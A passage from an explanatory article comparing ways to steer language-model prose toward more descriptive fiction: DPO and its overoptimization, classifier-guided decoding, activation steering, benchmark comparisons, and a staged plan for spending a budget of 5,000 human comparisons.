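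### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs that allowed a large divergence often performed best after only a quarter of the data, so even one full pass can be too much training.

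The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates about twice as closely as a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the results don't favor either one. For a given model size, accuracy at predicting preferences had no clear relation to the quality of the policy's text. Developers can't tell from the training statistics when to stop training, so they still need new judgments.

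Part of the problem is that the loss depends only on how much the chosen text's probability changes relative to the rejected text's. If the chosen continuation becomes half as probable as it was and the rejected one a twelfth as probable, the loss is the same as in the example above. The lost probability goes to texts that nobody has compared. Researchers call the fall in the chosen text's probability "likelihood displacement".

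*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the implied reward not being normalized, and finds that a few unusual tokens account for most of the shift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a modified loss under which the probability of chosen texts still falls, but by less. The fall may not be harmful in itself, since Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved as the fall grew and worsened only past a threshold.

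*Antislop* (2025) tested ways to stop a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from using thousands of overused patterns in creative writing. DPO suppressed 80% to 82% of them but lowered the writing-quality score by 6 to 15 points. The paper's own training method suppressed 83% to 92% with almost no loss in quality, and a sampler that blocks the patterns during generation removed all of them and slightly improved quality. Although these results come from the developers of the two methods that outperformed DPO, they suggest trying such a sampler before retraining a model whose only fault is stock phrases.

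### Guiding generation with a classifier

A classifier or reward model can also influence a text while the language model writes it. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of generation methods, calls this classifier-guided decoding. At each step, the program scores the likely next tokens and adjusts their probabilities, for example by multiplying each by exp(score/β).

Suppose the text so far is "The inn smelled of". The language model gives "food" a probability of 0.40 and "wet" 0.05, and the classifier scores them 0 and 1.5. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1 and 20.1, so "wet" goes from one eighth as likely as "food" to 2.5 times as likely. Changing β changes the strength of the steering immediately, without training the language model.

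An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to guiding generation token by token, because it was trained to score finished texts and here must score partial ones. One remedy, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is to train it on partial texts as well. Guided generation is also slow, because the usual approach queries the reward model for every candidate token, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes. With 20 candidates at each of 24 tokens, one continuation needs 480 scores, while best-of-16 sampling needs 16. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) reduces this computation with a reward model that scores every possible next token at once.

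According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance can recover much of the advantage of full fine-tuning. That result concerns general alignment, and there seems to be no published test comparing guidance with a good prompt for vivid writing.

### Adding a direction to the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. In its simplest form, researchers run two sets of texts through the model, one with the quality and one without, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The difference is a direction, v, which they add during generation:

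new activation = old activation + λ · v

The value λ sets the strength of the steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on emotional tone by having 190 people rate texts from 0 to 7. As λ rose from 0 to 0.35, the average rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80, but surprise barely changed, and texts became harder to understand. The researchers recommend a λ of about 0.15 and found that output often became incoherent beyond 0.35.

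Presa and de Oliveira come closest to testing descriptiveness. They looked for a "show, don't tell" feature using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many features. They compared free narration of 60 scenes with narration that followed an instruction to convey emotion through bodily reactions and sensory images, and chose the feature whose activity rose most with the instruction. Adding that feature's direction to Gemma's activations made it open the dinner scene with "The clink of silverware against bone china", followed by steam and murmured conversation. The unsteered version already had plenty of visual detail, so the clearest change is the added sound.

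The same approach worked less well in Llama 3.1. The steered text still included the phrase "the shadows of their hearts weighed heavy", which names an emotion instead of showing it. At a higher strength, the prose turned academic. The direction also affected more than style. When the researchers asked the model about its inner experience, the same strength produced lines such as "my body is a story being read". The evidence for the effect on fiction is limited to sample passages, without reader ratings. The researchers also found the feature using sensory writing that an instruction had produced, so a team could use the instruction instead.

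Prompts also act more selectively than a fixed direction does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens and hardly changes them at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern. The method outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks.

### What direct comparisons show

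*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on one task. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the abstract of a scientific paper in the author's style, given three of the author's other abstracts. None of the 328 authors had appeared in training. Style accuracy is the share of the model's abstracts that a classifier attributed to the right author. The second column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's abstract to the author's own.

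| Method | Style accuracy | Preferred to the author's own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Prompt with three examples | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Steering, computed direction | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Steering, predicted direction | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted LoRA weights | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| The author's own abstract | 41.5% | – |

In the two "predicted" rows, a second network produced the direction or the adapter from the three examples. The 22.9% for a prompt without examples comes from subject matter alone, since that model had no information about the author. Examples in the prompt made the imitation worse, steering helped a little, and fine-tuning helped most.

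Popp and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced quality, but their measure exaggerates the loss. A perfect imitation of the author would win half the time, so the fine-tuned abstracts' 39.0% win rate is 11 points short of that, while the 97.4% win rate mostly reflects the judge's known preference for AI prose. Some of the loss is real, because the fine-tuned abstracts were often repetitive. The study also did not use human judges to assess quality or test fiction.

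Prompting did much better in *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. An AI judge scored each answer on how well it conveyed the concept, whether it addressed the request and how fluent it was. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA 0.62, the difference between average activations 0.24 and sparse autoencoders 0.17. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor result for autoencoders. Many of the concepts were topics or particular words, so the ranking may not carry over to style. Prompting improved clearly from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter model while LoRA did not, which suggests prompting may have a larger advantage in today's models.

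How specific the request is also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Activation steering matched or beat prompting at the coarsest level but did much worse than prompting at the other two. Steering may therefore be enough to make prose more sensory in general, but a prompt is the better way to get one precise smell that belongs to the scene.

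The table brings these findings together with the earlier results on reward models.

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Control | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A clear request | Almost none | Detailed, but with no exact dial | Clichés |
| Training on examples | Good passages | One training run | Strong, set by the choice of passages | Copies other shared traits |
| DPO | Comparisons and model weights | Raters and one training run | Set by β and the stopping point | Probability moves to untested texts |
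| Guided decoding | A reward model and token probabilities | Many scores per text | Adjustable for each text | Exploits the scorer's errors |
| Activation steering | Contrasting texts and access to activations | Very little | A dial, best for coarse qualities | Less comprehensible text |
| Reward model, best-of-n | Comparisons | Raters and n samples per text | Set by n | Mild exploitation of the scorer |
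| Reward model with reinforcement learning | Comparisons and model weights | Raters and a complex training run | Strong, set by β and the stopping point | Drift and repetition |

A team can immediately switch off an instruction, guided decoding, steering or best-of-n. To undo training, it has to remove the adapter or go back to the earlier weights, so it should always keep those weights.

No published experiment seems to compare all these methods on one quality of style with the same human readers. There is also no fair test of whether a policy trained for descriptiveness beats the same model with a good prompt. In the nearest result, Li and colleagues report that their story writer, trained with a generative reward model, outperformed Gemini-2.5-Pro in overall story quality. But the two are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

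### The case for a reward model

A reward model can score behaviour that nobody can yet demonstrate, as with the simulated robot's backflips. An editor may recognise description that is vivid without slowing the scene, yet have no collection of passages that reliably do this. Fine-tuning would require that collection, but a reward model can be trained on just the editor's choices between passages. This advantage is smaller for vividness in general, because there is already plenty of vivid prose to use as examples. The editor also has to keep checking the texts that the reward model scores highest.

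A team can also reuse a reward model to select passages for fine-tuning, compare two prompts over thousands of excerpts, or rank a later language model's output after checking the reward model against raters again. DPO produces a trained policy, whose implied reward can also rank texts, but computing that reward requires two language models.

A reward model can improve the output of a language model that the team can't train. Best-of-n sampling needs only finished texts, so it works with a commercial model whose weights and activations are hidden. If the scores are flawed, the team can stop using them without having to repair the language model.

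### A decision with 5,000 comparisons

Suppose a team wants more descriptive fiction and can afford 5,000 comparisons, with testing included in that budget. The team should start with a prompt and buy most of the comparisons only if cheaper methods fall short. The thresholds below are reasonable choices, but nobody has tested them together.

1. **Prompt (300 comparisons).** Write several instructions, with and without sample passages, and pick the best by reading the results. Then have the team's editors compare its continuations with vivid passages by human writers, without knowing which is which. If the editors choose the model's text about half the time and find no recurring fault, the project is finished.
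2. **Examples (300).** If the prompt falls short and the team can collect passages that do what it wants, fine-tune on them. Compare the result with the prompted model, and keep the better of the two.
3. **Agreement (800).** Sample four continuations of each of 400 excerpts from the better model, and ask two raters to choose the most descriptive. Chance agreement is 25%, with a margin of about 4 points. If they agree less than 30% of the time, revise the question or stop, because there is little shared preference to learn.
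4. **Reward model (2,600).** Collect more choices of the same kind. Together with the 800 from the previous step, this allows 3,000 for training and 400 for measuring accuracy.
5. **Best-of-16 (1,000).** Let the reward model pick the best of 16 samples. New raters compare its pick with a single sample on 400 excerpts for descriptiveness, and others do so on 400 for overall preference. On the last 200, compare its picks with those of a prompted judge that uses a rubric.

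Three thousand comparisons is fewer than the 5,000 that worked in 2019, though current base models may need fewer. The team could start with the 43,827 human-labelled pairs of creative writing described in *StoryAlign*. Those pairs record which text people preferred, so the model would still have to learn what counts as descriptive from the team's own comparisons.

The reward model is worth keeping if its picks win at least 60% of the descriptiveness comparisons, do not lose on overall preference, and beat the prompted judge's picks by more than the 7-point margin of error. It is not worth keeping if its picks win less than 55% on descriptiveness, which could be due to chance, or if the prompted judge chooses equally well, since that judge needs no training comparisons. Between 55% and 60%, the decision depends on how much the team values a small gain. If the picks win on descriptiveness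 but lose overall, the reward model is probably selecting overwritten text, and the team should change the question before buying more answers.

A team with a successful reward model doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. If sixteen samples per passage cost too much and the team has access to the weights, it can first try DPO on the comparisons it already has, with raters choosing among versions saved during the first pass. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work only if DPO falls clearly short of the best-of-16 results.
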